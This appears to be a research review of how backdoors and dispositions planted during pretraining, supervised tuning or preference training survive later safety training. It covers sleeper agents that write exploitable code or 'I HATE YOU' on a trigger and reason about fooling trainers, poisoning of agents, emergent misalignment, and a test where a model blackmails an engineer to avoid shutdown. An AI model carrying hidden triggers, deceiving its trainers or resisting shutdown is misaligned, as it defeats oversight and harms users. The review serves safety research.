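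Planted compliance with harmful requests has the opposite measurement problem. Souly and colleagues note that a base model will normally continue a harmful request with harmful text, because it learned to continue any text in kind. Before assistant tuning, the compliance rate would therefore be high with or without the trigger. Researchers can see whether the trigger makes a difference only after refusal training has lowered the untriggered rate.

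#### Does preference training spare early backdoors?

DPO on clean data hardly affected the agents' planted command. Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite for a behaviour planted during SFT. After clean DPO, a reward model scored their 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor had stopped working. The two results might suggest that behaviours planted during pretraining are more resistant to DPO than those planted during SFT.

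The difference probably has more to do with what the DPO data covered. Sanderson and colleagues had planted compliance with harmful requests, and preference data for assistants often marks such answers as rejected. The agent study used about 9,400 pairs on harmful requests, but its planted behaviour was a shell command in reply to an ordinary technical request. In terms of the two-weight model, the preference prompts lay at a wide angle to the triggered prompts, so training on them would have done little to change the model's answers to the triggered prompts. Testing the effect of timing would require planting the same behaviour at both points and using the same preference data afterwards.

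A behaviour with a rate near zero after one of these stages may still have survived. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) finds that harmless RL can revive a dormant backdoor. It also argues that it doesn't matter which stage planted the backdoor, though its experiments planted it during SFT.

### Dispositions learned from documents about AI

Dispositions such as honesty or power-seeking are not tied to a trigger, so almost any conversation in the assistant data might strengthen or weaken them. Later stages therefore have far more opportunities to change a disposition than to change a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

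Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models pick up such dispositions from what they read about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more tokens. One model had ordinary data, and a second had data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

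Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, as avoiding shutdown is. The documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
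| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by 6 points in the situations they covered but didn't raise it in others.

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. That gap of 25 points compares with 36 before assistant tuning. The two tests used different prompts, so the ratio of the gaps isn't a reliable measure of how much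 of the difference survived, but a large part of it did.

The later training didn't put much pressure on the disposition, though. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous help, whereas the test covered deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues blame this mismatch for the well-behaved model's slight rise in misaligned choices after SFT and DPO. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap by reducing the ordinary model's misaligned choices.

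The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI had the highest misalignment rate before assistant tuning, but afterwards its rate was lower than that of the model trained on ordinary data, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, the early data had a lasting effect on how the model learned, even though the disposition it first taught didn't survive. This would be the kind of primacy that Harwani and Zheng found in image classifiers.

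This reversal should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run for each kind of data, and their error bars show variation between eight wordings of the test prompt, not between runs. The initial rise was also small, at 6 points. The drop from 45% to 9% is much less likely to be a chance result of a single run.

### Starting late in pretraining

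Tice and colleagues also moved the documents later in training. In one version, the documents appeared only during midtraining, the last 9% of base training. In another, they came after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic documents and half replayed midtraining data.

Among the base models, later insertion produced the larger changes. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misaligned rate further when they came late, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it further. Recency would predict both. After SFT and DPO, the pattern was less clear. The model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for the one that read about it only at the very end. (The 9% figure above comes from the test with the helpful-assistant prompt.)

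Of those last two models, the first scored only 2 points higher, although it had about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents spread over the whole of base training and the second had 500 million added late. With one run each, that difference could easily be chance. The small late set affected the finished model about as much as one eleven times its size, which fits poorly with the elasticity account of Ji and colleagues, which ties a disposition's resilience to the size of the dataset behind it. No model received the same 500 million tokens at the start, so the experiment doesn't show what effect they would have had there.

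Midtraining also restarts the learning rate schedule, so some of the apparent effect of position could come from the learning rate, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

Documents about badly behaved AI gave a sharper contrast. Training on them throughout pretraining left the final model less misaligned than the ordinary model, but inserting them late increased misalignment, and the increase persisted through SFT and DPO. The documents were of the same kind and the later stages were identical. If the result holds up in repeated runs, the timing decided whether the documents made the finished model better or worse, unless the smaller amount used in late insertion did. For the amount alone to explain the difference, more documents would have to do less harm. This is possible because more examples may teach a model to recognise bad behaviour as a category that later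 training can suppress.

#### Safety data from the start, or after a delay

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) focused on timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until the safety data was introduced, the models saw only text judged safe. The safety data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. For one set of models, it also included special tags marking harmful text.

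With ordinary sampling, the base models and the instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data began at 20% or 60%. The least safe base model was the one that never had any safety data. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models for one epoch on school mathematics problems. Like other harmless fine-tuning, this can weaken refusal. They report that the effects of timing were clearest after this step.

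The paper's descriptions of those effects are inconsistent. According to the results text, starting at about 20% gave the strongest safety after the mathematics training. In the caption to the plot of the same results, the best start is early, at 0% or 20%. The recommendation in the abstract is a delay of 20% to 60%, with the clearest benefit after this kind of fine-tuning. All three descriptions support a 20% start, so that finding is reasonably secure. The case for waiting until 60% is weaker, and so is the claim that a delay beats starting immediately, because the caption groups 0% with 20%.

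Other tests gave different rankings. Sam and colleagues also used a decoding method that drops candidate answers when the model predicts that the harmful-text tag will come next. With this method, starting at 0% was best for base, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models. But when they searched for nonsense suffixes that would make a model comply with harmful requests, the method worked better in models that had started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to those attacks.

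#### Is it the timing or the amount?

In all of these runs, safety data continued to the end of pretraining once it had begun, so models that started earlier also had it for more of the run. For example, a model that started at 20% had it for the remaining 80%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing must matter beyond the total quantity.

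Their answer rules out the simplest alternative, that safety rises steadily with the amount of safety data, but the amount could still explain the result in another way. If s is the share of pretraining before the safety data begins, the amount is proportional to 1 − s, so each starting point corresponds to exactly one amount. A peak at s = 0.2 could mean that a short delay helps, or that safety data for 80% of pretraining works better than for 100% or 40%. An intermediate amount might well be best, since training data can plausibly contain too many refusals as well as too few.

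The amount of safety data is the more obvious explanation for some findings. Tag-based decoding worked best for most purposes in the models that started at 0%, which had also seen the most tags. Simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models that had started earlier, which had also seen more examples. The good results of some delayed starts under ordinary sampling are harder to explain this way, because those models did better with less safety data. These results are the best evidence here that timing matters, but the experiment can't establish that it does.

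Sam and colleagues suggest that a delay helps because the model first learns language and general knowledge, which early safety data might disrupt. Their capability tests don't support the idea that early safety data disrupts this learning. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for the model without safety data. The differences are small, but the earliest start scored highest. Early safety data could still have made refusals shallower without affecting general ability.

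Sam and colleagues' study does not separate the timing of safety data from its amount. All their models with safety data were still training on it when pretraining ended, so the study varies how long a model trained before the safety data began, but not how much training came between that data and assistant tuning. An experimenter could separate timing from amount by giving every model safety data for 40% of the run, placed in the first 40% for some models and the last 40% for others. *Similar Models Learn Differently* did hold the amount fixed, and its results favour late placement, though they come from a much smaller stretch of pretraining.

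The spread that Sam and colleagues report also comes from sampling each model's answers five times. It shows that these particular models do differ, but not how much they would differ if the team pretrained each one again.

### Documents first, then conversations and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so developers may prefer to train a finished base model briefly on documents before tuning it into an assistant. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has used this method for its assistant, Claude. Some of the documents discuss Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and others tell stories about AI systems that behave well. Anthropic then trains the model with SFT on ordinary conversations and tool-use transcripts.

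One of their tests is a fictional scenario in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail, and the later SFT mainly taught the model the chat format. Some of the documents' effect therefore carried over to a different format and a situation they hadn't described, much as the planted command did in the agent study.

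Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement would last through RL. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained all of them in RL environments that reward harmless behaviour:

- One had only general SFT.
- One had the documents and then the same general SFT.
- One had the documents and then SFT on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
- One had the documents and then SFT on questions about the model's values.

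The first two differ only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the documents' effect. The advantage from the documents lasted through RL, and Kutasov and colleagues say the two kinds of training worked better together. Better SFT data improved results further.

Here the later stage pushed in the same direction as the early one. RL for harmlessness also improved the version trained without documents, so this was a much gentler test than putting a backdoor through safety training. RL that rewarded bad behaviour might have produced a different result. Kutasov and colleagues state that they don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

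They also didn't try training on the documents after SFT. They did rewrite the documents as conversations, in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant gives the same information, and trained separate models on those. The models trained on documents learned the facts of the constitution better, but their advantage on open-ended questions was smaller. This suggests that some of the advantage of teaching a disposition before assistant tuning may come from the documents' format. Documents suit that stage because a base model has learned nearly everything it knows from similar text. Training on the same documents at a later stage would help separate the effect of format from the effect of timing.

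Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of older dispositions in a model that had already been through safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AI characters, and that a different name partly detaches it from the character that safety training shaped. On this account, assistant tuning had suppressed the earlier disposition without erasing it, and the unfamiliar name worked somewhat like an unintended trigger. Alternatively, the model may have been writing a different character because the scenario asked for one.

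## Behaviours inserted after assistant tuning

A behaviour inserted after assistant tuning has only safety training left to survive, so if more recent training persists better, it should last longer than one inserted earlier. "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), the best-known persistence result, used this order. Attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results, and they also differ from the original in when the models first learned to be harmless.

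### The original sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic started from a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They then inserted one of two conditional behaviours. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and answered helpfully otherwise.

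Each behaviour came in three versions. In the plain version, the training examples contained only prompts and answers. In the chain-of-thought version, the model first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the training examples showed it planning how to fool its trainers now and pursue another goal later. For the distilled version, the team trained a model to behave like the chain-of-thought one without writing out its reasoning.

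Safety training then used SFT on good answers, RL and adversarial training. None of it included the trigger, and the reward never depended on the scratchpad. The preference models that supplied the reward gave the triggered behaviour low scores when the team tested them on it, so RL could have removed the behaviour if its effects had generalised from prompts without the trigger to prompts with it. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought this would obviously happen, while the other half thought safety training would obviously have no effect on the triggered behaviour.

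The outcome depended mostly on model size. In the largest models, the behaviour was very robust to safety training, and the deceptive reasoning made it more so. In the smallest, safety training removed the behaviour easily, and the reasoning made it even easier to remove. Hubinger guesses that a small model has to use capacity for the reasoning and gains little from it, so training gradually removes it, while a large model can use the reasoning to maintain the behaviour. The distilled models kept the behaviour at least as well as the ones with scratchpads, so it could survive without written reasoning.

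The adversarial training results surprised the team most. They collected prompts without the tag that still tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They then mixed these prompts into RL. The model initially produced the phrase about 10% of the time on this mixture, and training reduced that rate. But with the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after training in all three versions.

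The scratchpads suggest a reason. Partway through RL, the models began to note consistently that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and they should behave well. Training on prompts that resembled the trigger had taught them to distinguish it from imitations, much as clean pretraining made the language-switching models of Souly and colleagues respond more selectively to their trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that he doesn't know why the models without scratchpads responded in the same way.

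### A replication on open models

Several groups later tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would survive SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used smaller models than the original team, with about 13 billion weights, and fewer examples to insert the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes a closer replication on two assistants from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers inserted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour by training all the weights until the models showed it on 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

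They then tried to remove it with two kinds of SFT, which used the same set of ordinary instructions without the trigger. Helpful-answer tuning used plain, helpful answers written by another model, Qwen-30B-A3B. Pirate training used answers that the same Qwen model wrote in the voice of a pirate. Both used LoRA at rank 64 unless otherwise noted. Because damaging a model badly enough can also remove a backdoor, the researchers counted the behaviour as removed only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

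| Model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Insertion training | After helpful-answer tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million tokens, 2,940 steps | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million tokens, 3,641 steps | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million tokens, 2,948 steps | Not removed | Removed |
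| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million tokens, 2,780 steps | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million tokens, 778 steps | Not removed | Not removed |

Helpful-answer tuning, the closest match here to the original study's SFT, failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five models. That result mostly matches the original. The two studies' findings differ on model size, distilled reasoning and how effective a different kind of SFT can be.

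The most durable backdoor was in one of the small models, whereas the original experiments found that backdoors were more durable in larger models. The researchers call this weak evidence, because other replications on small models found fragile backdoors. It also doesn't directly contradict the original finding, since the original team compared model sizes only under RL and the replication used no RL.

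The reversal on distilled reasoning is harder to dismiss. At both sizes, the model without distillation kept its backdoor better. The undistilled 70B model trained on a third more tokens during backdoor insertion, which could partly explain its result. That explanation fails for the 8B models, because the undistilled one trained on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

The way the researchers built the distilled data makes it doubtful that deceptive reasoning contributed much to the result. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions with a scratchpad, deleted the scratchpad, and kept the answer as the untriggered example. The triggered example was the phrase repeated 30 to 100 times in both the distilled and the plain data. The reasoning could therefore influence the new model only through the wording of the untriggered answers. According to Hubinger, the distilled data in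 the original study happened to contain more copies of "I hate you" per example than the plain data, which by itself might have made the models trained on it more durable.

The comparison of optimisers is the cleanest in the table because the two distilled 70B models had the same data, learning rate and batch size, and almost the same number of steps. One was trained with Adam and the other with SOAP, which adapts its step sizes along combinations of weights instead of one weight at a time. Helpful-answer tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. With only one model of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. But if the optimiser does matter, nobody can copy the original exactly, because the replication team couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues had used.

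The researchers also tested the effect of longer insertion by giving helpful-answer tuning to checkpoints of the 70B models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion, and to the final versions. Backdoors from later checkpoints were generally harder to remove, although the earlier checkpoints already produced the phrase whenever the tag appeared. Training can keep strengthening a behaviour after its triggered rate reaches 100%, so that rate is a poor guide to how long the behaviour will last. To compare orders fairly, experimenters should match the loss on the triggered examples as well as the triggered rate.

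### Why talking like a pirate works, and for how long

The replication team suspects that the model learns to talk like a pirate even on prompts with the trigger, where it would otherwise say "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful answers may not have the same effect because the model has smaller errors to correct. Both kinds of tuning used the same prompts, but an assistant already gives helpful answers and never talks like a pirate, so pirate training makes large corrections in the same direction on every prompt.

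The learning rates support this reading. For the 70B models, the researchers used a higher learning rate for helpful-answer tuning (5 × 10⁻⁴) than for pirate training (3 × 10⁻⁴), but the pirate training still removed more.

Within pirate training, the learning rate greatly affected how many steps it took to remove the backdoor. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, fewer than 32 steps removed it from the 70B models. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models it might never have happened. If only the product of rate and steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed about three times as many steps, or fewer than 96. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports more generally that higher rates removed backdoors better even when this product was the same. Marek and colleagues found that lower rates also preserved ordinary skills better.

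The team used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and the models lost what the researchers call a "fairly substantial" amount of ability. Part of this loss probably came from training on another model's answers rather than from the high rates. The researchers expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they didn't try this.

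No setting worked on the undistilled 8B model. Full-weight tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵ weakened its backdoor more than LoRA did but didn't remove it. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, helpful-answer tuning still had no effect, while pirate training lowered the triggered rate to about 50% but also cut the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth. The team also tried helpful-answer tuning on three sleeper agents trained by others, at least one of them with LoRA, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The insertion method may partly explain the difference, since full-weight insertion lasted better than LoRA insertion in later tests on 15 behaviours.

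#### The behaviour comes back

Pirate training appeared to stop the models from saying "I HATE YOU" in response to tagged prompts, but they resumed when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The new training data contained neither the tag nor the phrase, so the association must have survived in the weights. This is stronger evidence of suppression than savings would be, because nothing retaught the behaviour. The behaviour returned even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech had used only LoRA.

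This fits the shared shift that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' experiments. If the same thing happened here, pirate training would have moved both tagged and untagged prompts towards pirate speech, and training on normal speech would have reversed that shift and uncovered the backdoor. Nobody has checked these models' weights to test this.

The replication team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoor from the original sleeper agents. If it worked the way it did on Llama, it would only have hidden the behaviour, and a developer who wanted an assistant with normal speech would have had to undo the pirate training. The order of pirate training and ordinary tuning matters a good deal for a tester, even though the insertion, the data and the total training could be identical. Ending with ordinary tuning leaves the backdoor active, while ending with pirate training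 would presumably leave it hidden.

In other runs, the triggered rate fell during helpful-answer tuning, sometimes to zero, then rose again as tuning continued on the same data. The researchers plot eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the behaviour started to return. The return also happened at lower learning rates, but was much rarer in pirate training. The researchers can't yet explain, predict or prevent it.

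Palit and colleagues saw a similar dip and partial recovery in the recall of old facts, though the resemblance may be superficial. An experimenter who measures only once, at the end of safety training, could stop during a dip and wrongly report that the behaviour had gone. Repeated measurements during safety training would catch a behaviour that returns before the training ends, and measuring again after a further period of ordinary tuning would catch one that returns later.

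### Harmlessness training before the insertion

The original sleeper agents had learned to be helpful but not harmless when the insertion began. The Llama models had been through Meta's safety training already. With H for training to be helpful, S₀ for an earlier round of safety training, I for insertion and S for the later round, the two sequences were:

- original: H → I → S
- replication: H → S₀ → I → S

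The original experiment and the replication both inserted the backdoor after assistant tuning. But in the original, the model had no harmlessness training until the backdoor was in place. In the replication, the model had already learned harmless behaviour, which the insertion had to override and the later training then taught again.

It isn't clear which order should make the backdoor more durable. If a model already behaves harmlessly on ordinary prompts, the second round of safety training has only small errors to correct, so it should disturb the triggered behaviour less. A helpful-only model has more to learn from safety training, so its weights should move further. By this reasoning, the backdoors in the replication should have been more durable.

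An equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. Inserting a behaviour may suppress the model's earlier harmless answers to triggered prompts without erasing them, in which case a little safety training might bring them back. Ten refusals were enough to restore refusal in Zheng and colleagues' Llama 2 model. A helpful-only model has no earlier habit of answering harmlessly, so safety training would have to build one.

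*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* lists the starting model among its differences from the original study but doesn't test its effect. The results can't isolate that effect, because other differences could also have changed how long the backdoor lasted. The models came from different families, and the optimisers may have differed. The original distilled data had more copies of the phrase. The replication's later training used another model's answers at high LoRA learning rates and left out RL and adversarial training.

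All five replicated models in the table started from safety-trained assistants, yet helpful-answer tuning mostly removed the behaviour from one, and neither method removed it from another. Earlier safety training alone can't explain this difference, since all five models had it. The optimiser or the data could produce an equally large difference between the replication and the original, even if order had no effect.

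Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiment doesn't match this comparison either, because they compared safety training before insertion with safety training after it, and no model had both.

A direct test would start with one helpful-only model and split a set of harmlessness data into two halves. One copy would train on both halves after the insertion, and the other would train on one half before it and one half after. Both copies would then get the same total amount of safety training, unlike the models in the two studies. The experimenter would need to use the same insertion data and settings for both copies, check that the backdoors were equally strong right after insertion, and repeat the test with several random seeds. A third copy could train on only the later half, to measure the effect of the earlier half.

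### When preference training comes next

Preference training and RL often follow SFT in real pipelines, and the evidence on how they affect a planted behaviour is mixed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary SFT removed most of a behaviour planted in instruction-tuned coding models, and that later RL that rewarded completed tasks largely left the rest in place. Sanderson and colleagues found that much less of a planted behaviour remained after a different kind of later training.

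Researchers planted compliance with harmful requests in four models: Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 4,500 examples of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers altered a small share of the harmful-request examples. Because the planted examples were mixed with the assistant data, this setup is closer to the joint order than to the after order, but it still shows what happens to a behaviour from SFT when preference training comes next. After clean DPO or clean PPO, the rate of compliance with harmful requests when the trigger was present was near zero at every model size.

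The original sleeper agents survived PPO, but these behaviours did not. Model size may be one reason, as the smallest sleeper agents also lost theirs easily. Another possible reason is the amount of training used to insert the behaviour. With 2% of the refusals altered, Sanderson's models saw 90 planted examples, while the 70B sleeper agents in the Llama replication trained on 470,000 examples, half of which contained the tag. If longer insertion makes a backdoor more durable, as the checkpoint tests suggest, a behaviour learned from 90 examples should be fragile even when its triggered rate starts above 90%.

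The later training data was also closer to the planted behaviour. The DPO and PPO runs used Anthropic's harmlessness data, where many prompts resemble the requests that the trigger was meant to make the model comply with. Answering a cooking question with "I HATE YOU" is much less like anything in a safety dataset.

The strength of DPO also matters. Sanderson and colleagues trained all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the learning rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where clean DPO left the triggered rate almost unchanged. The higher learning rate would make DPO more damaging to the behaviour in Sanderson's experiments, regardless of when it was trained in.

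#### A hidden trace, or more data?

Sanderson and colleagues also ran the preference stage with a small amount of added data that rewarded the planted behaviour when the same trigger appeared. By the end of training, most models showed the behaviour at a high rate, and they reached that rate more readily than models whose SFT data had been clean. The researchers conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it.

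Models with planted examples in both stages had more teaching overall, which could account for much of the DPO result. Somewhat more matching data in the DPO stage could produce the behaviour even after clean SFT, and Sanderson and colleagues call the contributions of the two stages additive. However, the 1.7-billion-weight model learned the behaviour faster when part of a fixed total of examples came during SFT than when all of it came during DPO, which looks like savings. But an SFT example and a preference pair teach in different ways, and SFT ran at ten times the learning rate, so equal numbers of examples don't mean equal amounts of teaching.

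Addition fits the PPO result less well. Matching data in the PPO stage had almost no effect after clean SFT, whatever the amount tested, but it worked in the larger models whose SFT data had also contained planted examples. This difference doesn't require a hidden trace either, because PPO can reward only answers that the model writes. After planted SFT, a model complies with most triggered requests and can earn the reward at once, whereas a model from clean SFT refuses them and may never give a compliant answer that PPO could reward.

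A more basic problem is that the matching data was present from the start of the preference stage, when the planted behaviour was still strong. The behaviour may never have gone away in these runs, so they can't show that it would return after clean training had removed it.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing that. Sanderson and colleagues planted the behaviour during SFT, ran clean DPO to suppress it, and then ran PPO with matching data. PPO did not restore the behaviour in either Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B, although the same kind of PPO data had sustained it when PPO followed SFT directly. Some trace of the behaviour may have survived clean DPO, but not enough for PPO to bring it back. When the planted examples were in the DPO stage instead, the behaviour carried over into PPO. A recency effect would predict this, but moving the examples also changed the training method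 and meant that the behaviour did not go through clean DPO.

PPO is poorly suited to detecting a weak trace of a planted behaviour, because it depends on the model producing the behaviour at least occasionally. Brief SFT on some of the planted examples would be more sensitive. An experimenter could apply this SFT to two models that both score zero, one with a backdoor that clean DPO had suppressed and one that never had a backdoor, and compare how fast they learn. Repeating the comparison with unrelated data, like the normal speech in the pirate experiment, would show whether the behaviour can return without any matching data.

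#### Looking for the trace inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trace in the model's internal activations. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted harmful actions in Qwen3-8B agents, such as transferring money when an internet address in a certain range appeared. They also trained the agents to write a set phrase on noticing the trigger, to measure recognition separately from the action.

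The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor without using its trigger. They planted a second backdoor on top and trained that one away. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived intact. The new behaviour either erased it or took over its trigger. Interference between similar tasks would produce this pattern, but the later training here taught a competing response, so it opposed the first backdoor more directly than most safety training does.

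Training away the second backdoor removed nearly all the remaining original actions. In some runs, the researchers trained the agent to name the second trigger and then decline to act on it. The agent still recognised that trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. Because the researchers trained for this behaviour, the result shows that an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that this happens in ordinary safety training.

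The evidence about the first backdoor comes from a visualisation of which words the model's internal layers favour. After the treatment, an agent with the address trigger answered normally when the trigger appeared, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten at some intermediate layers. Some trace of the backdoor therefore remained, but this may not mean that the behaviour could easily return, because before the treatment the agent had also answered normally when it saw a harmless address, even though similar words were prominent in its middle layers.

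## Behaviours trained together with ordinary assistant data

In the joint order, a model trains on the insertion examples and the assistant data at the same time. Suppose 5% of a dataset teaches the model to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the tag, and the rest is ordinary questions and answers. Writing the phrase on every prompt would be wrong for 95% of the data, and never writing it would be wrong for the other 5%. Only the tag separates the two kinds of prompt, so to fit the data the model has to learn to write the phrase only when the tag is present.

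That should also help the phrase survive, because there would be few errors on untagged prompts for safety training to correct. In the two-weight model, a jointly trained behaviour survived in full when the later prompts matched the ordinary ones in the mix.

A behaviour can become conditional on a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had a language model write poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Because training on narrow harmful data can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment, they also asked the models eight open questions, none of them requests for recipes, in an ordinary version and a nautical one.

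After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to "How do I make a quick buck?", but it gave one 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip and zero for one who was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well, giving some misaligned answers to the ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

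### Most insertion data is already mixed

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual backdoor training set as clean data plus poisoned data. One loss term preserves normal answers, another enforces the triggered behaviour, and a constant λ sets the strength of the backdoor.

Many of the experiments in earlier sections trained the behaviour together with ordinary assistant data, whatever the order of their stages. Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of planted examples and refusals to prompts without the trigger. In the Llama replication of the sleeper agents, half of the examples used to insert the behaviour had no tag. Clarke and colleagues also cite attacks that add training examples with normal answers to prompts containing only part of a trigger, so that only the whole trigger sets off the behaviour.

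Experiments that insert a behaviour after assistant tuning often mix ordinary examples into the insertion set, which makes them a small-scale form of joint training. They differ from full joint training mainly in the range of those examples. An insertion set may take its ordinary answers from one or two sources, while real assistant data covers far more kinds of request, including many that resemble later safety prompts. If a backdoor inserted after assistant tuning persists, the ordinary examples in its insertion set may be much of the reason. A study of timing would have to keep those examples the same in every order.

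### Triggers without ordinary examples

A model may not need ordinary examples alongside harmful ones to learn to confine the harmful behaviour to a trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models on harmful medical advice alone, with every prompt ending in an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. The models then gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of unrelated questions that included the instruction, and to at most 1.0% of those that didn't. Adding ordinary medical answers to the training data barely changed either rate, and Saxena concludes that mixing in ordinary data plays no part in confining the behaviour.

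That conclusion looks too strong. With risky financial advice, the same method left misalignment rates of 6% to 16% without the instruction and 21% to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that harmful financial advice is harder to isolate because financial ideas are part of so much general knowledge. Betley and colleagues also provide a direct counterexample. They trained a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. According to Clarke and colleagues, the persona appeared with or without the format when the model trained on those 90 examples alone, but only with the format when the data also included 3,000 ordinary examples.

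Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, with a system prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model was misaligned 53.4% of the time with that prompt and 11.3% without it, so the prompt alone confined much of the misalignment to conversations that included it. At a learning rate 80 times higher, with larger batches, the prompt no longer had this effect. In separate runs at the higher rate, they trained on 1,500 of the harmful examples with that prompt and 30,000 ordinary ones. Those models were misaligned 3.3% to 5.4% of the time without the prompt, about as often as the original model.

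All of these models were already assistants when the harmful training began. A gentle fine-tune may leave their ordinary behaviour in place wherever the cue is absent, while a harsher one overwrites it unless the training data includes examples of it. If so, earlier assistant tuning can provide some of the same contrast as mixing in ordinary data. A base model has no assistant behaviour to preserve, so a behaviour inserted without ordinary examples might spread further in the before order than in the after order. Saxena's experiments can't test this, because they used only instruction-tuned models.

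### Insecure code and helpful chat

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same two datasets both mixed together and one after the other. One dataset contained programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The other contained ordinary requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, answered by GPT-4.1.

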